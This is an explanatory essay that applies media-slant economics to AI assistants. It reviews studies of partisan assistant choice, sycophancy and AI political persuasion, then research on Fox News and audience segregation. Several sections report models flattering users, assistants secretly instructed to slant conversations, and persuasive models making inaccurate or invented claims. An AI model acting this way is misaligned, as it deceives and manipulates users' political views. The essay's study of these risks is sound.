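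Adding slant towards the reader's belief reduces the contradiction but increases the distortion. The reader's preferred slant is the point where the two effects balance, which is where χs = φ(b − d − s). Solving for s gives

s = φ(b − d) ÷ (χ + φ)

A reader who doesn't mind contradiction (φ = 0) wants no slant. If φ and χ are both 1, the reader wants the newspaper to move halfway from the facts to the reader's belief.

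Take that second case, put the facts at 0, and spread readers' beliefs evenly from −1 on the left to 1 on the right. The most extreme readers want slants of −0.5 and 0.5, while a reader in the middle wants none. A single newspaper serving all of them would aim at the average belief, so it would report these facts straight. (It wouldn't always be accurate. If the facts were at 1, it would still slant towards the average belief and report 0.5.)

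### Why competition can widen slant

In the same example, two competing newspapers would choose slants of −0.75 and 0.75, which are more extreme than any reader wants. They would do this to limit price competition. If both papers carried identical news, readers would buy the cheaper one, and the papers would undercut each other until the price reached zero, since the theory ignores production costs. When their slants differ, each paper can charge more because some readers will pay extra to avoid the other.

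Losing moderate readers limits how far apart the two papers move. Suppose the left-wing paper softened its slant from −0.75 to −0.5 while its rival stayed at 0.75. Once both had adjusted their prices, the left-wing paper's share of readers would rise from 50% to 54%, but its price would fall from 3 to about 2.7, so its revenue would fall by about 2%. Moving out to −1 would also reduce its revenue by about 2%, because the higher price wouldn't make up for the lost readers.

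Moderate readers do badly in this market unless they read both newspapers. Both are slanted, but each reports the facts that the other omits.

Competition increases slant only when readers disagree. If all readers held the same belief, two competing newspapers would both offer exactly the slant readers wanted, as a monopoly would, but at a lower price.

### Reputation and ownership

Economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro showed in 2006 that a source can benefit from slanting its reports even when readers want only the truth. People who can't check a report judge its source partly by how plausible the report seems, which depends on what they already believe.

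Suppose, with invented figures, that a user is 80% sure that a higher minimum wage destroys jobs. The user thinks an unfamiliar assistant is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or useless (right half the time). If the assistant agrees about the minimum wage, the user should raise their estimate of the chance that it is good from 50% to about 60%. If it disagrees, they should lower that estimate to about 34%. The assistant therefore earns a better reputation by agreeing, even though the user reasons correctly in both cases.

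In this theory, slant shrinks when people soon learn the truth from another source. There would be little incentive to slant an assistant's forecast of next month's unemployment rate, but more to slant a claim about the minimum wage that economists may still be disputing in ten years. Competition can also reduce slant here, because a rival's report may expose an error.

In a 2010 study, Gentzkow and Shapiro measured the slant of American daily newspapers by comparing their language with that of members of Congress. Republicans were more likely to say "death tax", for example, and Democrats "estate tax". Newspapers' slant followed the politics of their potential readers, which accounted for roughly a fifth of the variation in slant between papers. Ownership explained almost none of it, according to The Economist's *A Biased Market*.

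That finding is evidence against the idea that media slant mainly reflects owners' opinions, but it describes an average across many local papers. A determined owner can still influence slant, as Musk has with Grok.

### How far does this apply to AI?

Applying these theories to AI assistants is inference, because the market differs from the newspaper market in several ways.

Training a leading model is so expensive that few companies can do it. Like the single newspaper, a company that serves users from both parties has good reason to stay near the middle. But building a partisan product on somebody else's model is much cheaper, as with Truth Search, so high training costs don't prevent political competition altogether.

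Price competition may also be weaker among assistants, since many people use them for free, and Mullainathan and Shleifer point out that their result depends on it. If two assistants cost the same whatever their slant, neither can charge more by moving away from the other. In the newspaper example, each would then gain users by moving towards its rival, and both would end up in the middle. Many users will probably also choose an assistant for its coding or writing and put up with its politics.

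Personalisation could have a larger effect because an assistant, unlike a newspaper, could give each user a different slant. In the example, users would get slants ranging from −0.5 to 0.5, with an average size of 0.25. That is less than the 0.75 from two competing newspapers but more than the zero from one. Mullainathan and Shleifer similarly argue that a monopolist that owns two newspapers would cater to readers' tastes but would have no reason to go beyond the most extreme of them.

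Competition between personalised assistants might not reduce the slant either. Each user would be like an audience whose members share the same belief, and in the newspaper theory, two competing papers give such an audience the same slant as a monopoly would.

One model can already serve users with opposing beliefs, since Törnberg and Schimmel found that models gave self-described conservatives very different answers. But the Princeton audit found that, on average, ChatGPT's memory only slightly changed the answers real users received, so full political personalisation remains hypothetical.

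Personalisation would also make slant harder to detect. Anyone can compare two newspapers, but users don't normally see the answers an assistant gives to other people. Users can't dislike an omission they don't notice, so failing to notice it has the same effect as a lower χ. In the example, lowering χ from 1 to 0.25 raises the most extreme users' preferred slant from 0.5 to 0.8.

The history of newspapers suggests that a market can reward partisanship or neutrality. According to research that Hall cites in *AI's Political Architecture*, almost 90% of urban American dailies that covered politics in 1870 advertised a party affiliation. In the 20th century, as printing became cheaper and journalism became a profession, newspapers also began to compete by reporting facts neutrally.

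### Which assistants do partisans choose?

Political identity predicts which assistant people choose, even when they have a financial reason to pick the most accurate one. Michael Heseltine and colleagues found this in an experiment, *Political identity drives choice of large language models*. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*.

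In the experiment, 1,884 Americans judged answers from four AI systems and later chose one of the systems to use. Half saw the brand names and half saw neutral labels. The researchers also varied whether political or general-knowledge questions came first. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, while Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The gap between the parties was 10.3 percentage points in the first task and 19.9 points in a later task that paid for accurate answers.

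A gap of that size still leaves a lot of overlap between the two parties' choices. If 40% of Republicans chose a particular assistant, for example, about 20% of Democrats would too. The increase between the two tasks also doesn't show that payment made people more partisan, because they had more experience with the systems by the second task.

Overall, 71% of participants returned to a model they had preferred earlier, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Figures that Törnberg and colleagues give for a simulation imply that the rate was about 77% with brand names and 65% without. Brands therefore seem to matter, but they can't explain most of the loyalty. Törnberg and colleagues caution that people may return to a model out of habit, because they think it is better, or because it suits their politics.

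Payment for accuracy should discourage people from choosing an assistant just because its answers are pleasant to read. But some people sincerely believe that the assistant closest to their politics is the most accurate, as Gentzkow and Shapiro's theory of reputation would predict, and payment doesn't discourage them from choosing it. A Republican who thinks most assistants have a liberal bias might choose Grok to avoid slant.

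*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) found even stronger sorting when the political difference was obvious. The researchers built two fact-checking chatbots on GPT-5.1, one with left-leaning instructions and news sources and the other with right-leaning ones. In one of their two experiments, 293 Americans chose between the chatbots after seeing examples of each one's sources, such as the Guardian and MSNBC for the left-leaning chatbot and Fox News and Breitbart for the right-leaning one.

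The left-leaning chatbot attracted 89% of liberals, 75% of moderates and more than a third of conservatives. The other 64% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. The experiment offered no neutral chatbot, so it can't show how many people would have preferred one. The moderates' choice suggests that people judged the news outlets on quality or familiarity as well as politics.

The right-leaning chatbot was slightly less accurate, correctly labelling 80% to 86% of true headlines across both experiments, compared with 88% to 91% for the left-leaning one. Users couldn't have known this when they chose, so choosing the right-leaning chatbot doesn't show that they valued agreement above accuracy.

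Early signs of partisan sorting also appear outside experiments. In preliminary research cited by He and colleagues, Republicans on X tended to choose Grok for fact-checks over Perplexity, a more neutral assistant also available there.

### Do people prefer neutral answers?

When people judge individual answers, they often prefer the less slanted ones. Hall, who worked with Westwood on the study in which 10,007 Americans compared models' answers, reports in *AI's Political Architecture* that Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest ratings to answers without a slant. Democrats did rate left-slanted answers higher than Republicans did, and Republicans rated right-slanted answers higher.

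The researchers also told models to take a neutral stance. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that readers found the resulting answers less biased and of higher quality, and were more likely to trust them. These answers used words such as "complex" and "balance" more often. *Measuring Perceived Slant* reports that Republicans also became modestly more interested in using the models in future.

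One weakness of the ratings is that the same readers judged both slant and quality. Someone who opposes the death penalty may judge an answer against it to be sensible and unslanted. The link between neutrality and quality would then partly reflect readers' preference for answers they agree with.

In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by writing the slant into the answers. They took 200 questions on 20 disputed issues from Reddit posts and had GPT-5.4 answer each one in several ways. Some answers argued for one side, while balanced answers gave each side a short paragraph. The 7,434 participants stated their position on four of the issues and then rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it or how.

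The researchers converted agreement with the statement "I approve of this AI response" into a score from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree). These are the averages for GPT's answers:

| Answer | People on the conservative side | People on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Argues for the reader's side | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT's default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Argues for the other side | 0.47 | 0.48 |

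On average, people preferred answers that took their own side over balanced ones by only 0.06 points. They preferred balanced answers over ones that took the opposing side by 0.21 points, more than three times as much.

The newspaper theory predicts this pattern because it assumes that a reader's displeasure grows with the square of the distance between the report and the reader's belief. In the earlier example, the most right-wing reader loses 0.5 points of utility when the newspaper switches from that reader's preferred slant to a straight report, and another 1.5 when it switches from there to the left-wing reader's preferred slant. An approval score isn't a measure of utility, so the similar ratios may be a coincidence, but the overall pattern fits the theory.

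The averages don't show that people strongly preferred one-sided answers on some issues. Conservatives' approval was 26% lower for balanced answers on abortion than for answers on their own side. Liberals' approval was 14% lower for balanced answers on moving police funding to social services. One participant rejected a balanced answer on school vouchers because "there are not two sides of this coin".

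GPT's default answers lost much more approval among conservatives than among liberals. Replacing them with balanced answers would raise conservatives' approval by 0.08 and lower liberals' by 0.03. This may help explain why neutral instructions increased Republicans' interest in using the models, although approving of one answer in a survey is very different from choosing an assistant.

### Do people prefer agreement in conversation?

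People seem to value agreement more when they are discussing their own opinions or behaviour. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied conversations about personal conflicts rather than politics. Participants trusted the sycophantic model more and, according to the 2025 version of the paper, rated its answers about 9% higher in quality than less agreeable ones.

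In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues found a similar preference in three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* reports that people enjoyed the conversations because the chatbot validated them. The researchers write of people's "preference for and blindness to sycophantic AI". Users who don't recognise agreement as bias can ask for a neutral assistant and believe they have found one when it agrees with them.

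But more flattery doesn't always make an assistant more popular. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss three policies, including a ban on single-use plastics, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4 mini. One version was instructed to put accuracy before agreement, another to be mildly sycophantic, and a third to be strongly sycophantic. The fourth had no special instructions.

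Participants found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the version without instructions. But they didn't rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the one without instructions. With only about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a small difference.

The ordinary version may already have been agreeable enough. In a separate test, it agreed with users' stated views 72% of the time, compared with 55% for the accuracy-first version and 90% for the strongly sycophantic one. When simulated users pressed the models to accept wrong answers, the accuracy-first version was right 82% of the time, the ordinary one 60% and the strongly sycophantic one 9%. Users gave lower ratings to the version that was most accurate under pressure, though they could not easily have seen that advantage in a conversation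 about plastic bags.

The accuracy-first version had instructions to point out problems in the user's reasoning and to hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good argument. Participants may have disliked the criticism rather than the lack of political support. A balanced assistant that explained both sides without correcting the user might have scored better.

### Stated preferences and behaviour

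These studies seem to conflict largely because they offered participants different alternatives. Rathje and colleagues compared agreement with challenge, and He and colleagues compared a left-wing chatbot with a right-wing one. Stray and colleagues included balanced answers, which were nearly as popular as agreement. People can therefore prefer agreement to contradiction and still be fairly happy with balanced answers.

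The setting probably also matters. Participants in the studies by Westwood and by Stray read answers to someone else's question. In a conversation, users have often just defended an opinion, so a balanced reply can feel like a rebuke. Hall suggests in *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* that people may want neutral answers on reflection but enjoy agreement in the moment. This is plausible, but the studies can't confirm it because no participant judged the same conversation both in the moment and on reflection.

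The experiments also don't show which assistant people would keep using. A better test would have people use two versions of the same model for several weeks, one balanced and one slanted toward their politics, and then let them choose between them. Without such a test, researchers can't tell whether people prefer an assistant because of its slant, because they are loyal to the brand, or because they sincerely believe it is more accurate.

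A developer that learns from users' ratings has to decide which preference to measure. A thumbs-up button records people's immediate reaction to an answer, and OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update showed that relying on such feedback can encourage flattery. Even a small change to the question could matter. When Stray and colleagues asked people whether an answer was fair, rather than whether they approved of it, balanced answers scored no more than 2% below answers that took the reader's side.

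## How far do slanted answers move people's opinions?

A model instructed to argue for one side can move people's opinions by several percentage points in a single conversation. Models without such instructions seem to move them much less, and the most careful experiment so far detected no effect. Even a model secretly instructed to persuade changes few minds in everyday use, partly because the subject rarely comes up.

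### Conversations with a deliberately slanted model

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, each talk with one of three versions of GPT-3.5. One had liberal instructions, one had conservative instructions and one was neutral. The researchers didn't mention that the model might be biased.

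In one task, participants played a mayor dividing spare money among four services. They proposed a budget, discussed it with the model and then submitted a final version. These are the average changes when the model's politics opposed the participant's, in percentage points of the budget:

| Participants and model | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats, conservative model | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
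| Republicans, liberal model | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

All four changes of 5 points or more differed significantly from the changes with the neutral model. The smaller ones did not.

The other task measured opinions on obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, which conservatives usually favour. Here too, Democrats moved towards the conservative model's position and Republicans towards the liberal model's. But on two subjects that liberals usually favour, the neutral model made both parties more favourable, and the liberal model had no more effect than the neutral one.

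The slanted models mostly worked by emphasis, like the selective answer on the minimum wage. Their persuasion techniques were much the same as the neutral model's, but the conservative model's answers, for example, focused more on security.

Both tasks probably made people easy to influence. Few participants would have had firm views on covenant marriage, and the budget had no real consequences for them. Almost half of them asked for the model's opinion on how to divide the money.

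### Does a model's ordinary lean persuade anyone?

Most assistants have no instructions to take a side. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared models with and without such instructions. They showed 1,523 Americans four policy proposals, on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. Participants said whether they supported each proposal, either immediately or after discussing it with a model for three minutes.

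The researchers told some models to argue for the left-wing or right-wing side, and told others only to stay on topic and behave naturally. They picked models whose survey answers on that subject were among the furthest left or right of the 43 they had tested.

Telling a model to argue increased the shift towards its side by 10.6 percentage points. Without that instruction, the estimated shift was −0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Given the margin of error, the true shift could be at most about 1.4 points, assuming the study's statistics convert to percentage points at the same rate as its other results. Models that weren't told to argue also didn't detectably move people to the left overall, even though nearly all models lean left on US issues.

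The study also reports an average shift of 3.5 points across both kinds of model and compares it with the effect of campaign advertising. The whole effect came from the models told to argue, so the average is a poor estimate of how far ordinary assistants move opinions.

The null result has limits too, and it doesn't settle the question. The models were chosen for their survey answers and may have shown little slant in conversation. In an early study with a contrary result, *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) reported that voters moved towards the Democratic presidential candidate after talking with models that hadn't been told to persuade them. That study used older models and asked about candidates rather than policies, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

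A side experiment in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) is a better test of the selective answer. The researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that gave either a more positive view of it or a balanced account of its pros and cons. Among 2,922 participants, the positive version made attitudes 0.17 standard deviations more favourable than the balanced one. Slant can therefore persuade users when it is strong enough and they are discussing the subject.

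### Models built to persuade

Models whose only task is to persuade have the largest effects. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) describes a study that Lin and colleagues published in Nature in 2025. Two months before the 2024 presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans chatted with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. On a 100-point scale of candidate preference, the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump.

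A shift of 3.9 points on that scale doesn't mean that 3.9% of people changed their vote. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, the conversations seldom changed how people planned to vote.

Similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles moved opposition voters by about 10 points. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that the biggest shift was among about 500 people discussing a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics. Americans had been hearing about Trump for years, so their opinions of him may have been harder to change.

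In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied what makes a model persuasive. They had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, then compared their opinions with those of people who had no persuasive conversation. A model told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points, and one told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Some techniques from the psychology of persuasion, such as appealing to the listener's own moral values, moved opinions less than the simple instruction did.

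Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average. This is somewhat reassuring about assistants that remember a lot about their users, but the experiment measured only whether personal details make an argument more convincing. Those details could still change which side the assistant argues for.

A conversation was also 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) had found no clear advantage for either interactive or tailored messages over a generic one. Tailoring added little in both studies, but their results differ on whether conversation helps.

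### Persuasion at the expense of accuracy

The most persuasive models were less accurate. David Rand, who worked on both large studies, explains this roughly as follows: if a model has five solid facts against a $15 minimum wage but is told to give twenty, it will have to use weaker ones and may start inventing them.

Across all the conversations in the British experiments, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. But when GPT-4o had instructions to concentrate on information, its share fell from 78% to 62%. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions:

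| | Average set-up | Most persuasive set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16% | 30% |

That works out at about one inaccurate claim in an average conversation and six or seven in the most persuasive kind.

The falsehoods themselves don't seem to persuade people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The number of claims mattered more than whether they were true, so a developer could remove some false claims without making the model much less persuasive.

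In all three countries in Lin's experiments, models supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) notes that this happened even though the models had instructions to stay factual.

### Eight weeks of everyday use

All these experiments guaranteed that a political conversation would take place. In their main experiment, Velez and colleagues tested what happens without that guarantee. They built an assistant with web search and the other usual features, and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of normal use, the researchers secretly instructed some participants' assistants to argue against the user's opinion on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. The assistants were to raise the subject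 only where it fitted naturally, such as in a conversation about jobs.

Eight weeks of the covert campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction. Another group used the ordinary assistant for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved their opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. The covert campaign shifted support for a proposed payment of $1,500 a month by an estimated 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance. The single conversation shifted it by an estimated 21 points.

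Part of the explanation is that people seldom saw the message. The assistant raised basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was meant to persuade never saw the subject mentioned, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings.

But exposure can't explain the whole gap. Among people whom the covert instructions reached, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of one open conversation. The covert argument was weak because it was made in passing, in chats about subjects such as household bills. The sentences mentioning basic income typically came to 54 words in a covert conversation and 212 in an open one.

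Users of the covert assistant were also slightly more likely to call it biased and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it, although they sent about as many messages as other users. A company that slanted its assistant more strongly would risk losing customers.

This is the best evidence on everyday use, but it only tests slant that the assistant slips into conversations about something else, on a single issue. A general political lean would affect the answers users get when they raise politics themselves and want to know more. Those conversations are rarer, but each could have a larger effect. The experiment also used a subtle instruction on a little-discussed issue. A company willing to be less subtle might change opinions more, but opinions on a more familiar issue would probably be harder to change.

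### Fading and competing sources

Opinions drift partway back after the conversation ends. About a third of the effect in Lin's American experiment remained after a month, according to Vargiu and Nai. In the British research, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, about 60% of the shift in attitudes to social media remained after three weeks.

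Participants in a persuasion experiment usually hear only one side. Outside the experiment, people also hear from friends, news outlets and rival campaigns, and can stop listening to any of them. This should weaken the effect of a slanted assistant, especially during a well-publicised election.

Repeated use could counteract this fading, because someone who asks an assistant about politics every week may encounter the same slant again before the last effect is gone. Aldahoul and colleagues raise this possibility, but their experiment covered a single session. Weekly surveys in the eight-week experiment showed no sign of a growing effect, but most participants encountered the message no more than a few times. Nobody has followed people who regularly discuss politics with a slanted assistant for a year or more.

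### Does knowing about the bias protect people?

Warning people beforehand that a model may try to persuade them reduces its effect on their opinions but doesn't eliminate it. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some participants that models can have instructions to persuade and may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning reduced the change in opinion by about half. Telling people which side the model would argue for made no significant further difference.

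Accusations of partisan bias also make a model less persuasive, even when it is giving people good information. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT argue with 2,144 Americans who held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party, and saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with one of its politicians. ChatGPT changed their views 28% less than it changed the views of people who got no message. The people who saw the message also wrote more and argued back more. Politicians who call a chatbot biased could therefore make their supporters harder to manipulate, but also less likely to accept accurate corrections.

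Noticing a model's bias without being warned about it may not protect people from being swayed. In the experiment by Fisher and colleagues, 54% of the people who used a slanted model recognised that it was biased, but their opinions shifted about as much as those of people who didn't. The groups were small, and the researchers asked about bias only after the conversations, when some people may have already changed their minds. People who said they knew more about AI than average were somewhat less affected on a few measures, but Aldahoul and colleagues found no such effect of familiarity with AI models.

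### From a few users to an electorate

A shift among the people who ask an assistant about an election becomes much smaller when it is spread over everybody who votes. Consider an election between two candidates with these assumptions:

- One million people vote, and using an assistant doesn't affect who turns out.
- 8% of them ask an assistant about the election, the share of all US adults in Pew's October 2026 survey.
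- Every assistant favours the same candidate.
- The answers persuade 3 in every 100 of these users to switch to that candidate. This is generous for an ordinary lean, since it is about twice the most that the results from Aldahoul and colleagues leave room for.
- A third of those who switch still support that candidate on election day.
- Nothing else that voters see or hear cancels the effect.

Of the 80,000 people who ask, 2,400 switch and 800 remain switched. Each one takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin changes by 1,600 votes, or 0.16 percentage points. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

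| Changed assumption | Net votes switched | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 0.16 points |
| 1.4 in every 100 users switch, not 3 | about 370 | 0.07 points |
| A quarter of users have an assistant that favours the other candidate | 400 | 0.08 points |
| The effect doesn't fade | 2,400 | 0.48 points |
| 40% of voters ask, not 8% | 4,000 | 0.80 points |

If 40% of voters asked an assistant and the effect didn't fade, the margin would change by 2.4 points, enough to decide a close election. But this would also require every assistant to lean the same way and persuade more people than assistants with an ordinary lean seem to. Velez and colleagues add that people who raise politics with a chatbot are probably more politically engaged than average, and such people tend to be the hardest to persuade.

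The risk is probably greatest in contests that voters know little about. The Massachusetts ballot measure produced the largest shift in Lin's research. Ballot measures and judicial races also drew the most requests to Claude for voting advice. In such contests, more voters may consult an assistant, fewer will have firm opinions, and there will be less news coverage to correct a slanted answer.

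## What did partisan news media do to polarisation?

Partisan television news in the United States has changed people's votes and opinions. Its long-run effect on polarisation is much less certain, because that depends on who watches.

Suppose the average Democrat wants a minimum wage of $17 and the average Republican wants $10, and a conservative channel lowers the minimum wage its viewers want by $1. If only Republicans watch it, the gap between the parties grows from $7 to $8. If everyone watches, the gap stays at $7, and if only Democrats watch, it shrinks to $6. A channel can therefore persuade many people without polarising them.

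### What more choice did to audiences

Before cable, Americans who turned on the television in the early evening had few alternatives to the news. According to Prior's *Post-Broadcast Democracy* (2007), three-quarters of those with their sets on watched network news. Cable and the internet let partisans choose news that suited them, and theories of media slant assume that they prefer such news.

Markus Prior, a political scientist at Princeton, was more interested in people who don't care for news and could now watch films or sport instead. In *News vs. Entertainment* (2005), he asked 2,358 Americans what they liked to watch. The more media choice people had, the better their taste for news or entertainment predicted how much they knew about politics and whether they voted.

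Elections can become more polarised this way even if nobody's opinions change. For example, an electorate might have 60 strong partisans, 42 of whom always vote, and 40 moderates who prefer entertainment to news. If the number of moderates who vote falls from 20 to 10, their share of voters drops from 32% to 19%, and politicians have less reason to appeal to them.

This explanation fits recent elections less well. Turnout in 2020 was the highest for a presidential election in more than a century, but American politics hardly became less polarised as a result.

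### The arrival of Fox News

Comparing Fox News viewers with other people can't show how the channel affects them, because conservatives are already more likely to watch it. DellaVigna and Kaplan, in *The Fox News Effect* (2007), avoided this problem by comparing towns with and without the channel. Fox News launched in October 1996, and local cable companies added it at different times. By November 2000 it had reached about 20% of the 9,256 towns in the study, and often one town had it and a neighbouring town didn't for reasons unrelated to their politics.

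Between the 1996 and 2000 presidential elections, the Republican vote share rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns that got Fox News than in similar towns that didn't. The two groups had shown no such difference between 1992 and 1996, before the channel existed. Republican Senate candidates also gained, although Fox gave most of their races little coverage, so the channel seems to have helped the party as a whole, not just George W. Bush. Some of the gain came from higher turnout rather than people switching parties.

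To estimate what share of viewers Fox persuaded to vote Republican, DellaVigna and Kaplan divided the change in the vote by the change in the audience. In one version of the calculation, Fox's arrival raised the Republican vote share by 0.42 points and the share of residents who recalled watching Fox in the past week by 12.7 points, which gives 3.3%. Adjusting for turnout and for people who already voted Republican raises this to 3.4%.

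The estimated share of viewers whom Fox persuaded depends heavily on who counts as a viewer. If only people who watched for at least half an hour at a time count, Fox's arrival increased the audience by just 3.7 percentage points, and the same change in votes implies that it persuaded 11.6% of those added viewers. Across all versions, the estimates range from 3% to 28%.

Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, later found that nearly 40% of the places DellaVigna and Kaplan had counted as lacking Fox on cable already had it. With more accurate data, the estimated gain for Republicans fell to between 0.26 and 0.36 percentage points. That is still enough to matter in a very close election like the one in Florida, where Bush's 537-vote win gave him the presidency.

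### Channel numbers

By 2008 nearly every cable system carried Fox, so Martin and Yurukoglu used channel numbers instead. People watch a channel more if it is number 25 than if it is number 65. Fox's number in a given area depended partly on which positions were free when the local company added it. The numbers didn't follow local politics, since they predicted neither how a county had voted in 1996 nor how much Fox its satellite subscribers watched. (Satellite services used the same channel numbers nationwide.)

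Where Fox News's channel number was one standard deviation lower, people watched it for about 2.5 minutes more per week. This raised the Republican presidential vote by an estimated 0.3 percentage points among the people whose viewing changed. The 2.5 minutes is an average, so a few people who watched much longer may account for most of the effect. Martin and Yurukoglu found no clear effect for MSNBC, which moved to the left only around 2006.

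The paper also models how viewing and opinions influence each other over several years. In this model, removing Fox News from cable would have lowered the Republican share of the vote by 0.46 percentage points in 2000, 3.6 in 2004 and 6.3 in 2008. The effect grew because Fox's audience roughly doubled and its coverage moved further right.

The estimate for 2008 is hard to believe. Barack Obama won by about 7 points. If Fox added 6.3 points to the Republican share, he would have won by about 20 points without it, close to Lyndon Johnson's landslide in 1964. The model's later estimates depend on an assumption about how influence builds up over the years, so they are weaker evidence than the basic comparison of channel numbers.

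### Paying Fox viewers to watch CNN

Election results show that votes changed, but they don't show what viewers learned or came to believe. Political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla studied this directly in *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes* (2025), an experiment with 763 regular Fox viewers who were willing to watch CNN for money. According to CJR (2022), 92% of participants were Republicans.

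Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel* reports that researchers paid 304 Fox viewers $15 an hour to watch CNN instead in September 2020, and made no such offer to another 459. They quizzed the paid group on what CNN had broadcast. The group watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week.

The two channels covered different events. Fox said very little about how much higher infection rates were in the United States than in other countries, while CNN gave less attention to the agreements Trump had helped broker between Israel and Arab states. Broockman and Kalla call this "partisan coverage filtering", and it works like the selective answer on the minimum wage.

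People who switched to CNN became more supportive of voting by mail and less likely to believe that Democrats were trying to steal the election with fraudulent ballots. They also became more doubtful that Fox would report it if Trump did something bad. But their views on policing, climate change and race hardly changed. In Picot's *Priority Theme Spotlight*, Broockman and Kalla say that ratings of Trump fell by 3 points on a feeling thermometer, and that they saw no effect on how people voted in 2020.

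This doesn't necessarily contradict the studies of Fox's effect on elections. Those studies covered whole populations, including Democrats and people who rarely voted, and Fox's arrival had its largest effect in Democratic districts. The participants in the CNN experiment were mostly committed Republicans who had been watching about 14 hours of Fox a week, so a month of CNN was unlikely to change many of their votes.

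The changes in opinion didn't last either. Lempinen (2022) reports in *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* that after two months most participants had gone back to Fox and to their earlier opinions. The effect of CNN may have worn off by itself, or renewed exposure to Fox may have reversed it. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because participants could choose their own channels again.

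If Fox did reverse the changes, its influence depends on people continuing to watch. A single month would then be a poor guide to the effect of watching one channel for years.

### How separate are the audiences?

Persuasion is more likely to polarise people if liberals and conservatives follow different news. Gentzkow and Shapiro's *Ideological Segregation Online and Offline* (2011) measured this separation with an isolation index, which researchers had used to study racial segregation. The index compares the audiences of outlets conservatives use with the audiences of outlets liberals use.

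Suppose there are only two news sites, and 100 conservatives and 100 liberals each visit one of them (all figures invented):

| | Conservative visitors | Liberal visitors | Conservative share of audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Site B | 40 | 60 | 40% |

Calculate the average conservative share of the audience for each group, then subtract:

- Conservatives: (0.6 × 60%) + (0.4 × 40%) = 52%
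- Liberals: (0.4 × 60%) + (0.6 × 40%) = 48%
- Isolation index: 52 − 48 = 4 percentage points

The index would be 0 if both sites had the same mix of visitors and 100 if no site had both liberal and conservative visitors. It rises slowly at first. If the sites' audiences split 90 to 10 instead of 60 to 40, the index would be 64.

For online news, Gentzkow and Shapiro's index was 7.5, about what the two sites would score if their audiences split 64 to 36. The Benton Institute gives their figures for other media as 1.8 for broadcast television news, 3.3 for cable, 4.8 for local newspapers and 10.4 for national newspapers. Online news was also significantly less segregated than people's face-to-face contact with neighbours and co-workers. Many people visited sites with a partisan audience, but they usually visited more moderate ones too.

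The index measures who uses an outlet, not what it reports. A heavily slanted channel with a mixed audience would have a low score, and might persuade more people than one watched only by people who already agree with it. In 2000, 29% of the people who recalled watching Fox in the past week were Democrats and 38% were Republicans, so the channel had many viewers it could persuade.

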